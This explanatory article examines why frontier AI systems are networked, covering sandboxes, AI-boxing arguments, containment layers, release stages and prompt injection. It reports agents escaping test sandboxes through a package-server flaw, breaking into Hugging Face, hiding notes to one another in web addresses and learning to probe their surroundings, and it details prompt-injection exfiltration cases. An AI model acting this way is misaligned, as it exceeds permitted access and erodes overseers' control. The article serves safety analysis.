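# Why frontier AI systems are connected to the internet and sold to the public, and what this means for safety

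## Isolation, networking and release: the basic ideas

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on large groups of linked computers and sell access to them over the internet. Anyone with an account can ask a model questions, and in many products the model can also search the web, run programs and edit the customer's files. Early debates about AI safety often assumed that the makers of a powerful AI would keep it on an isolated machine and study it until they had grounds to trust it. Companies work differently today for technical and commercial reasons. The difference matters for safety because it affects how well a company can contain a model, protect it from theft, monitor what it does and withdraw it.

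Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. A cluster is a group of linked computers used to train, test or run models. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as writing text.

### What a model can reach at each stage

In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model has no tools at this stage and its output goes only to the training program, so it has no ordinary way to contact anything. Only the staff who run the cluster can reach the model. But *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objects that companies train their models on machines with internet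 connections, most of them in commercial cloud services.

The model next goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Many of the tasks, such as repairing a program, require actions, so developers use a sandbox, which Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, describes as a controlled and restricted environment for running code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carried out the model's actions. For some tasks, OpenAI disabled internet access but let the model install software through a package mirror, an internal server that fetches public software and stores it. The sandbox therefore had no direct internet connection, but it could connect to a server that had one.

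The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox, on the machines that hold its weights, and only its commands run inside. An agent "escapes" a sandbox when its commands reach computers they should not, which can happen without the weights moving.

Testing uses much the same equipment but is riskier because it often involves fewer safeguards. A released model comes with classifiers, refusals, monitoring and account controls that prevent harmful use. Testers who want to know the full extent of a model's abilities often switch some of these off, as OpenAI did for its cybersecurity tests. Safety then depends more on the sandbox, which does not always belong to the developer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports a case in which a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm let a model onto the internet.

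A company may then have its own staff use the model, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it also releases the model to customers. The model can be given more access this way than any customer would grant. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have rejected giving its model, Claude, enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

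After release, what a model can access depends on the product. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's machine and works with its files and command line, though its sandbox blocks the network unless someone permits a connection. Both products can use the same model weights. An agent used by a staff engineer in the month before launch may have far more access than the chat service released afterwards, so a model's access does not necessarily grow as it approaches public release.

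### Three questions about reach

Asking whether a model is "online" combines three independent questions: whether the model can send data out, whether outsiders can send requests in, and whether anyone can copy the weights. A chatbot without tools may take millions of requests a day from the public but can send data only to the users who make them. An agent in a training sandbox with web access takes no requests from the public but constantly sends data out. If someone downloads a model to a laptop and disconnects it from the network, that copy neither sends data nor receives requests, but the developer has permanently lost control of it.

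An air gap, the absence of any network link to the outside, deals with the first two questions and makes the third much harder for a thief. Most real systems are less isolated than that, and for them outbound traffic is the difficult part. Even reading a web page sends a message out, because the address in the page request can contain any text the sender likes. Yudkowsky's rules for his 2002 AI-box experiment included this loophole. In their example, a gatekeeper grants "input-only" access through a connection that can send arbitrary page requests, which a real AI could obviously use to escape. In 2026 OpenAI found its agents passing notes to one another in much this way, with the text packed into web addresses.

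Developers commonly restrict outbound traffic with an allowlist, a set of approved destinations, but data can still be stolen through a destination on the list. Anthropic encountered this problem with Cowork, a desktop product that works on a folder the user chooses. Cowork needs Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model on the provider's servers, so the allowlist had to include it. An outside report then showed that a malicious file in the folder could instruct Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the upload through because it went to an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows every function available there, and it changed the filter to accept only requests that carried the session's own credentials.

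The Cowork case also shows how the outbound and inbound questions are linked. The attacker never had an account on the victim's machine. He only needed the model to read his text and treat it as instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Once a model can fetch web pages, anyone who writes one has a way to send it text.

The third question depends mainly on which people and software have permission to read the weights. There is also a slower route, called distillation, in which a customer uses only ordinary requests to collect a model's answers in bulk, then trains another model on them. This produces an imitation, but the customer does not obtain the original weights.

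### The proposal to keep an AI in a box

The older literature calls this boxing, confinement or containment. It is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or systems well beyond that. Yudkowsky's 2002 page opens with the simplest form of the proposal, which is to put the AI in sealed hardware, leave one channel of communication with its programmers, and let it out only when they are convinced that it is safe. He answers that the programmers are the weak point, because a mind much cleverer than theirs would talk them into opening the box.

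He tested this by playing the AI himself, in a private text chat, against people who said they could not imagine being persuaded. Yudkowsky offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first test and $20 in the second for holding out for at least two hours. Under the protocol he wrote up afterwards, and says he followed, the AI player could not offer real-world rewards, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that released the AI did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse for any reason or none, and neither side would ever reveal what they had said. Both gatekeepers let him out. His later post *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists another 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached his subjects himself, set no time limit, and got out in some trials but not others.

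Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. There are no transcripts, the players chose one another, and a gatekeeper in a game has less to fear from saying yes than a real one would. The wins do count against the belief that a person who has firmly resolved to say no can rely on that resolve. They are little evidence of how often a trained team with rules would give way, and the protocol excluded committees.

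One response is to narrow the channel. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined what they called an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, and found that even this presents considerable challenges. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed narrowing the channel further by limiting a confined AI to a small number of multiple-choice answers, which leaves it little room to persuade anyone.

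Boxing also leaves little room for use, which is a stronger argument against it than the experiment provides. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* describes an AI that may speak only to one person, Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. To build what it designs, Alice must carry out steps she does not fully understand, so the AI can act through her without manipulating her. Any channel that makes an AI useful also gives it a way to act, and an AI with no channels, such as one buried in concrete, is safe but useless. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly called a perfectly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless", in a line quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The same survey cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. This does not rule out containing one particular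 system, and an engineer can unplug a network cable without solving the general problem.

### What an imperfect barrier can do

The most practical reply came from people who accepted much of this. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats the container as laboratory equipment. Developers will have to test systems they do not understand, and the paper observes that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. A container lets developers run those tests and trust the results. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) agrees that containment is not a long-term solution, but argues that it gives developers time to build systems that would not need it.

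Their example shows how a system might break out without malice, by pursuing the goal its makers gave it. An AI learning to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest score explores the game's bugs, as human players have done, and finds one that lets it run its own code and write the largest number the score field can hold. If the surrounding software can register a bigger number, the AI has a reason to break into that software too, and then into the server it runs on.

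Babcock and colleagues argued that an air gap alone is not enough. Developers tend to create unplanned connections to get around technical problems, and a disconnected AI could still falsify its own logs or leave something in the hardware for the next test. The container must therefore also protect the records, allow a full reset between tests, make runs repeatable, and stop separate experiments from communicating. It also needs tripwires, which are checks that halt the AI when it does something suspicious. The AI must not be able to remove them or inspect them in detail. Any one barrier may have a flaw. When Babcock and colleagues looked up the main sandboxing and virtual-machine products for their 2017 paper, they found that every one had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They proposed using several different barriers in layers, with an alarm on the inner layers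 to warn of a partial escape before it becomes complete.

*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) defines containment as preventing, detecting or otherwise controlling what passes between an AGI and humans. Under this definition, a barrier that fails at prevention may still succeed at detection. Anthropic now runs something close to the 2016 tripwire. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

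The reply holds only if the alarm is on and somebody acts on it. In 2026, agents got out of test environments at more than one company, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on those tests, but the company later calculated that it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That autumn, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), an essay by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reopened the old question in light of these events. The human gatekeeper has also turned out to be weak in a more ordinary way than Yudkowsky expected. Claude Code used to ask its users' permission for each risky step, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw.

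Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light measures take about as much effort as developing and using a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones, such as the multiple-choice channel, severely hinder it. They predicted that developers in a competitive race would not accept heavy containment, because any who did would fall behind. But they thought a future AGI would probably run on a cluster of machines connected to one another but not to the internet.

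### The range of release

Release is a separate choice from containment, and it has degrees. The table runs from the most closed option to the most open.

| Option | Who can use the model | Where the weights are | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's staff | The developer's cluster | Nearly everything: it can stop the model and lock the weights away |
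| Vetted partners | Organisations and people the developer has checked | Usually the provider's servers | Access, though partners keep what they have made or learned |
| API | Customers' programs | The provider's servers | Access, though customers keep the outputs and may have trained other models on them |
| Public subscription | Anyone who signs up or pays | The provider's servers | Access, at the cost of disrupting a large public |
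| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anywhere | Only the official download: existing copies keep working |

Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the public does not get. General availability means that anyone can sign up without individual vetting, as OpenAI allowed when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Many APIs are equally open, so the third and fourth rows differ more in the kind of customer than in how tightly access is controlled. In a staged release, a company moves through these options in steps, taking each one only when enough time has passed or it has the evidence or safeguards it needs. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have started releasing models to selected partners first. A company can also stop early, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release to the public.

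Under the first four options, the developer can still switch the model off. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, and blocked its own researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). The prototype was in the top row of the table because it was never meant for the public, but it still reached other people's computers. Switching a model off does not undo what it has already done, and becomes commercially harder as more customers build on the model. Publishing the weights is irreversible. A thief who copies the weights can move a model straight to the bottom row, whatever release the developer had planned.

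## Why training and testing clusters are connected

Training calculations could run on the kind of offline cluster that Babcock and colleagues expected. Once the training data is in storage, the chips constantly exchange data with one another but don't need to contact anything outside the cluster. Companies connect clusters to the outside so they can gather data, install software, supervise the machines, give models realistic tasks and earn money from the chips.

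Some of this traffic brings in material that a company could copy in advance, check, and load into a disconnected cluster. The rest is live exchange, which a company cannot copy in advance because each message depends on the reply to the previous one. But a live exchange does not always need the public internet, because a private line between two buildings can carry it.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical data center layout. Staff log in through an access zone, which also receives outside datasets and customers' requests. Behind it are storage, management systems and a computing zone that prepares data, trains models and answers customers. Real companies' networks may differ from this generic design, but it shows how one facility comes to have several outside links for unrelated purposes.

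### What each connection carries

Collecting training data involves sending requests over the internet and downloading very large amounts of text, images and video. The machines that do this must be online, but pretraining can run entirely on other machines that use a copy of the data made in advance. The exception is training on streaming data, where the model keeps updating as new data arrives and a copy would soon be out of date.

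A company could enforce the one-way flow in hardware. Uptime Institute (2026) describes data diodes, which are gateways with physically separate equipment for incoming and outgoing traffic. Operators can use them to protect a data centre's control systems. A cluster with only the incoming half could receive data but not send any. Incoming data can still do harm if someone has planted instructions or misleading examples in it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes an air-gapped design for training and internal use that should withstand the most capable state hackers. All outside data would stay in an isolated staging area until it had passed automated checks and human review. The paper acknowledges that reliably detecting hostile content is an unsolved research problem. It is also hard to imagine people reviewing a whole pretraining dataset.

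Installing software also sends out a small request and brings in a file, but developers often don't know in advance which packages they will need. A stored collection of packages works for people who accept a fixed list and slow updates. Test systems depend on the internet in less obvious ways. TianPan.co (2026), an engineering blog, describes typical test systems that download a dataset from Hugging Face when they run, send answers to another company's model for grading, and upload the scores to an online dashboard. The dataset is easy to copy, but the grader is harder to replace because the company must run a substitute model inside the cluster and measure beforehand how closely its grades match the original's.

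Renting computers from a cloud company creates a live connection, through which the renter sends commands and receives logs and results. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* gives OpenAI's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud as an example. Copying data in advance can't replace this exchange. But training doesn't require renting, and a company that owned its data center could run the same job from a control room on site.

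Remote staff need the same two-way traffic. Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) notes that training is not interactive, so companies can put the hardware in remote places, far from the model's eventual users. Most researchers are presumably far away too and must work over a network, though it can be a private one. Thiergart and colleagues would let staff in a remote office, such as one in San Francisco, use the air-gapped network over encrypted links if the office met the same physical security rules as the data centre.

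The heaviest live traffic comes from training one model at several sites. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each site trains a copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites repeatedly combine the adjustments they calculate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites near existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. The fibre could be entirely private, but the plan conflicts with the draft standard, which would confine each group of machines holding the weights to one building and move large transfers between buildings on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out multi-site training. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange their updates once a day by physical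 delivery.

Serving customers requires a live connection, because strangers' requests come in and answers go out. A company could use a separate cluster for this, but sharing one saves money. Uptime Institute describes training hardware as either fully engaged or completely idle, and says the only other job it can do is inference, which means running a finished model. Customers' requests can therefore fill gaps between training runs. We are inferring that leading developers share their chips this way, based on the hardware and on NIST's generic layout, which puts both jobs in one zone.

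The claim that clusters exchange traffic with outside test companies is also an inference from how such services usually work. Either the vendor sends test questions in through an API, or the developer's model sends commands out to a test environment on the vendor's machines. The vendor could instead deliver the whole environment for offline use, but it would then have to hand over its test materials, and the developer would have to run the vendor's code inside its own network.

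The reason most specific to AI agents is reinforcement learning on tasks that use a shell (a command line) or a browser. A shell task, such as repairing a program, can stay inside the sandbox until the model needs to download a package. A browser task sends out a request for every page, and the model chooses each page after reading the one before. Developers can replace some live websites with imitations. In one OpenAI training task, the model had to post on a social media site that OpenAI hosted locally. This works when the developer knows in advance which site the task needs, but much less well for open-ended research, where the model may follow a link to any site.

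### OpenAI's research environment before July 2026

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company met these needs. Its research system gave every training or test run its own container, an isolated workspace with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set the container's network access separately, with rules that varied by task. It intended some tasks to run without internet or tools, and others to have limited browsing or package installation. At least one of OpenAI's training experiments in May 2026 had internet access, although *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* states that AIs do not get it during training.

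OpenAI had considered the risk of outbound traffic. It designed the controls to prevent unauthorised connections and contact with forbidden sites, and to show which model did what. It balanced these protections against letting agents do their work, based on how it understood the threat at the time.

When an agent in one of these containers tries to install a Python package, network rules block it from contacting the public registry, the online library where programmers publish packages. The install command goes instead to Artifactory, a package server made by the company JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. The container identifies itself with a credential that OpenAI had given to many runs. If Artifactory already has the package, it sends the stored copy and nothing leaves OpenAI's network. Otherwise, it downloads the package from the public registry, passes it to the container and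 keeps a copy for later requests.

*Package and Repositories Use Cases*, a general manual from JFrog, describes the steps inside Artifactory. Google Cloud documents the same procedure for its own package service, so this is a common design. OpenAI confirms that its own server went online to download packages.

The term "package mirror" is a little misleading. Strictly, a mirror is a copy made in advance, but JFrog's *Remote Repositories* explains that this kind of store is a proxy, which starts empty and fetches each package only when someone requests it. The first request for any package therefore triggers a request to the outside world, containing a package name chosen by the agent. If the package does not exist, Artifactory by default waits 30 minutes before checking for it again. Artifactory also has an offline setting, in which it returns only what it has already stored. That would make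 the store a true advance copy, although the server could still have a network connection.

For tasks that needed browsing, OpenAI could connect the container to WebCache, a separate service that gave access to internet content under central controls. Judging by OpenAI's brief description and the service's name, the agent's browser probably sent each page request to WebCache, which checked it against its rules and returned either a stored page or a fresh one. WebCache could certainly contact live sites, because agents used it in May 2026 to create a repository on Hugging Face, which they could not have done with saved pages alone.

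### One service away from the internet

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that the test environment had not given its models "direct Internet access". This was accurate, but the container was allowed to connect to Artifactory, which was allowed to connect to the internet. OpenAI's technical report calls this indirect path transitive access.

A firewall around the container can ensure that the container connects only to Artifactory, but it cannot control what Artifactory requests from outside. Artifactory's software should contact only the registries that its administrators have listed. If a flaw lets a user make it contact any other address, which is known as server-side request forgery, the container has internet access in practice. OpenAI's agents first used such a flaw in May 2026, more than a month before the break-in.

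OpenAI could have added a second firewall that let Artifactory contact only the approved registries. This would have greatly restricted the connection, but as the Cowork case showed, approving an address can also allow unintended uses of it.

Relying on a package server as a barrier is also risky because the server is a large, complicated program. JFrog's manual lists about thirty package formats, and the server has to read files in each of them, many written by strangers. Artifactory is a good tool for making installation reliable, but withstanding an agent that searches for unknown flaws is a much harder requirement.

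The shared server also weakened the separation between runs. Each agent had its own container, but many containers used the same Artifactory with the same credential, so agents could read files that others had left there. To find out how isolated a container is, an engineer has to list every service it can contact, everything those services can contact, and who else uses those services.

### What disconnection would cost

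The best evidence about speed comes from the weeks after OpenAI discovered the break-in. On July 20, 2026, the company shut down the container service that it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a sharp fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a limited, safer way to execute code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

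OpenAI's delay was probably longer than a cluster disconnected from the start would cause, because the company was rebuilding systems designed around a connection. It was also expanding its monitoring and testing its defences during the same weeks, so network restrictions caused only part of the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing cost of investigating the break-in, which is separate from the cost of disconnecting a cluster.

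A later restriction is easier to interpret. On August 7, OpenAI confined its forthcoming Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

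So the chips mostly kept working, but progress on one model slowed. Isolating a single dangerous model therefore costs less than the July shutdown would suggest, but it may also do little to slow a company's research as a whole. Stopping everything is harder to justify commercially, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the cost of lost computing time among the factors that complicate decisions about containing an attack.

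Disconnection also breaks tasks that need internet access. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The sandbox blocked the internet, so the agent had no legitimate way to finish. Four days later, another agent received a task that depended on a protein database file it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but it found it difficult to ensure that every task works as planned in training runs of this size.

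Broken tasks can make a model less safe. OpenAI found that the models involved in the break-in had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings during training, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. In some cases training rewarded them for it. A developer that blocks the network without changing the tasks may therefore teach its models to look for ways around the block. The developer can address this by putting the necessary files in the sandbox and removing any task that still cannot be completed offline, which is tedious but straightforward. A model trained this way would probably be worse at browsing, because it would get less practice with the live web, where pages change and links fail. OpenAI's figures measure computing power, so they don't show how much worse it would be.

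Under the design by Thiergart and colleagues, staff could use the network only from secure areas, with no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Any code for the machines that hold the weights would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run. AI developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of the level the draft standard aims for, and that without a change of course, companies will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research.

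Coding agents could make working on an isolated network less inconvenient. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. A developer can run its own agents inside the network, so its staff would lose web search and online manuals but keep a capable assistant. This would mainly help companies that already have a strong model to install.

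An air gap also takes continuing effort to maintain. O'Brien (2026), in *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity*, writes that many data-centre operators separate the systems that run the building from their ordinary computer networks. But they often cross the gap for reporting and maintenance, using USB drives, software interfaces or remote-access portals. Babcock and colleagues had predicted unplanned connections of this kind. A company that made offline work too awkward would give its staff a reason to create such connections.

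### Which stages could work offline

Pretraining is the stage that could most easily be done without an internet connection, because the model has no tools and the company can assemble the data beforehand. Staff can supervise the run from the site or over a private link. The main technical obstacle is the size of the run. If it needs more electricity than one site can supply, the company must choose between linking several sites and keeping the weights in one building.

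The case for disconnection is strongest in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers often run them with safeguards switched off. Disconnection may also cause little disruption to these tests. The only network access OpenAI described for its July cybersecurity tests was for installing packages. To close that route to the internet, the company could have stored the likely packages in advance and then disconnected the package server. Some runs would have failed when an agent needed an unusual package. That seems acceptable in a test of whether a model can break into software, though this is a judgement in hindsight. OpenAI has since barred its high-risk research from direct and indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific needs.

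Whether reinforcement learning needs an internet connection depends on the task. Mathematics tasks don't need one, and many programming tasks need only a good local stock of software packages. Tasks that involve searching the web need either live access or a large collection of saved pages. A developer could therefore train on the offline tasks in a disconnected cluster and run the browsing tasks in another. It would then have to move updated weights between the two, which creates another transfer to protect.

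Disconnecting internal deployment is harder but may be possible. Agents that help with research need the company's code, data and computing power, which can all be kept inside the same isolated network. The draft standard explicitly covers this use. The agents would have no contact with outside services, which would have little effect on running experiments but would make it harder to read the latest papers. The design is still a proposal, and the group behind it aims to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029.

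A disconnected cluster cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues allow no publicly accessible systems on their network, so a company that wanted to sell a model trained there would first have to copy the weights to a connected cluster. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. A company that depends on customers can keep a model offline during training and testing, but has to connect it to sell it.

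## Why deployed models are given internet access

A company can offer a model to customers over the internet without letting the model use the internet itself. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, for example, the model could not look anything up. Companies have since given their models internet access because customers want answers and services that a model without it cannot provide.

### What a model lacks without a network

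A model's training data stops at a cutoff date, so it lacks information about anything later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives a cutoff of June 2026, so the model was at least two months out of date from the start. The gap grows for as long as customers use the model. Without internet access, it can't look up today's prices, news or train times, or recent changes to the software a programmer is using.

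A model without internet access answers from memory and has no sources to show, so the user cannot easily tell a well-founded answer from a guess. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, on factual questions without letting it look anything up. It declined fewer questions than its predecessor and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. A model with web access can link to a page that the user can check, although it may misread that page.

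An isolated model cannot act either. It can explain how to cancel a subscription, but the user has to do the cancelling.

Claude produces only text, as Anthropic notes, but tools let it use the internet. The provider's software first gives the model a list of available tools and the format for requesting each one. When the model needs a fact, it writes a request in that format, such as a search for a timetable. The software recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is reading. The model then continues, and may write another request to open one of the pages.

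A browser agent works in the same way but with smaller steps. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reproduced some of the commands available to Operator, an early OpenAI agent. These commands included pressing keys, typing text and dragging the mouse through a list of positions. After a command like this, the software usually sends back a screenshot, which the model uses to decide what to do next.

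The model never contacts a website directly. It sends requests to the provider's software, which can refuse a request, record it or ask the user first. Most defences against misuse operate at this point. But if the software carries out every request, the model can do nearly anything a person at the same keyboard could.

### From search to always-on agents

OpenAI's WebGPT, a research system from 2021, could search the web, follow links and quote passages to support its answers. Microsoft brought live search to a public chatbot with Bing chat in February 2023. A month later OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, which let the model send requests to other companies' services, such as travel sites, if those companies built an interface for it. In October 2024 Anthropic demonstrated computer use, which didn't need special interfaces. Claude looked at a screen and operated the mouse and keyboard, so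 it could try to use almost any website or program made for people.

OpenAI took longer to release an agent of this kind. Futurism's *Agent Orange* cites a report by The Information that the company was still struggling with prompt injection. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser that ran in the cloud, to subscribers who paid $200 a month (Willison 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Six months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which had a virtual computer and was also available to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*).

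Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, followed in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reports that OpenAI planned to discontinue Atlas in August 2026. The company's new product was ChatGPT Work, which people with free accounts could try through the desktop app. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* explains that Work could repeat a task on a schedule or start one in response to an event, for example by updating a presentation when feedback arrived by email.

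OpenAI announced Dots, its always-on agents, on September 29, 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that they run on the GPT-6 Astra model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives some typical tasks: watching an internet bill for price rises, checking apartment listings against a budget, or searching a connected inbox for recent purchases that have since gone on sale. With permission, a dot can log in to websites using saved passwords. In the United States it can also buy things, though the user must approve every purchase. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses.

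At first, personal accounts needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, to use these agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that this was because the agents use a lot of computing power and a limited launch would help OpenAI learn how people use them. On December 2, about two months after the launch, OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI credits improvements in efficiency, but it also has competition. Keverenge points out that Meta's Muse can do some of the same jobs for free.

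A person who asks a chatbot a question is usually there to read the answer, but a dot may visit many websites while its user is asleep, so nobody sees a strange page or a bad decision until later.

### How much tools improve the answers

A developer can measure the gain from tools by giving one model the same test with and without them. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, using a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary named after the benchmark, the model answered 56.8% of the questions correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools. The difference is about 200 questions, or nearly a fifth of the number it missed without tools.

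Web access probably accounts for only part of this gain, because the version with tools could also run code and work through up to 3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). But an exam with fixed answers is a poor test of web access, which is most useful for finding current information. A model may reason well enough to solve a hard physics problem unaided, but it still has to look up this morning's exchange rate.

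Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores with tools of 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 74.2% for Fable 5.2 on the same exam. This 8.6-point gain is slightly larger than the 7.9 points that tools added to Mythos Preview's score. So on academic questions, tools have raised scores about as much as one model update. Without tools, a model could not book a table or monitor a bill at all.

### Why reading the web is dangerous

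The main security risk of web access is prompt injection, the kind of attack that worked against Cowork. It is possible because search results, emails and web pages reach the model as text, alongside the user's request. Developers train models to trust some of this text more than the rest, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes reliably resisting these attacks as a hard, open problem.

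OpenAI gives two examples. In one, a user asks an agent to find an apartment, and hidden text in a listing makes the agent recommend it regardless of what the user wanted. In the other, a user asks an agent to deal with overnight emails, and text in one of them makes the agent find the user's bank statements and send them to an attacker. A browser agent can encounter such text almost anywhere. In a later post about Atlas, OpenAI listed attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and social media among the possible sources.

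An attacker can steal private data in this way only if the agent reads text that a stranger could have written, has access to the data, and has some way to send it out. Programmers sometimes call this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the email example, the agent reads the attacker's message, has access to the statements in the mailbox, and can send them out by replying.

Removing any one of these stops the theft. An agent that reads only files written by its user won't encounter an attacker's instructions. An agent that is logged out of every account may still fall for an attack, but it has no private data to give away. An agent that cannot send anything out may collect the bank statements but cannot deliver them. In the last two cases, an attack can still do other harm, such as making the logged-out agent recommend the wrong apartment or making the other agent delete files.

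Many of the tasks that people most want to delegate require an agent to have private data, read text from strangers, and be able to send data out. An inbox supplies the first two together, because anyone can send an email. An agent that can't reply to email can still leak data if it can open web pages, since page requests can carry data too. A dot with a connected inbox and a browser therefore has all three. When OpenAI gives it its own email address, strangers could have another way to send it text, unless OpenAI limits who can write to it.

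### How often attacks succeed

Several tests from 2026 measured attack success rates. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the July results for Opus 5, including a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a comparison by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, with an OpenAI model. The tests used different attacks, so rows from different tests are not directly comparable.

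| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
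| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios, ten attempts at each | 0.09% on average, or 0% with a reviewing model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Trajectory Labs, same scenarios | 19.03%, or 5.83% with a reviewing model |

Persistence helped attackers a great deal against Opus 4.6, raising their success rate from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% after 200. If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, they would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt, which suggests that some attacks are much harder than others.

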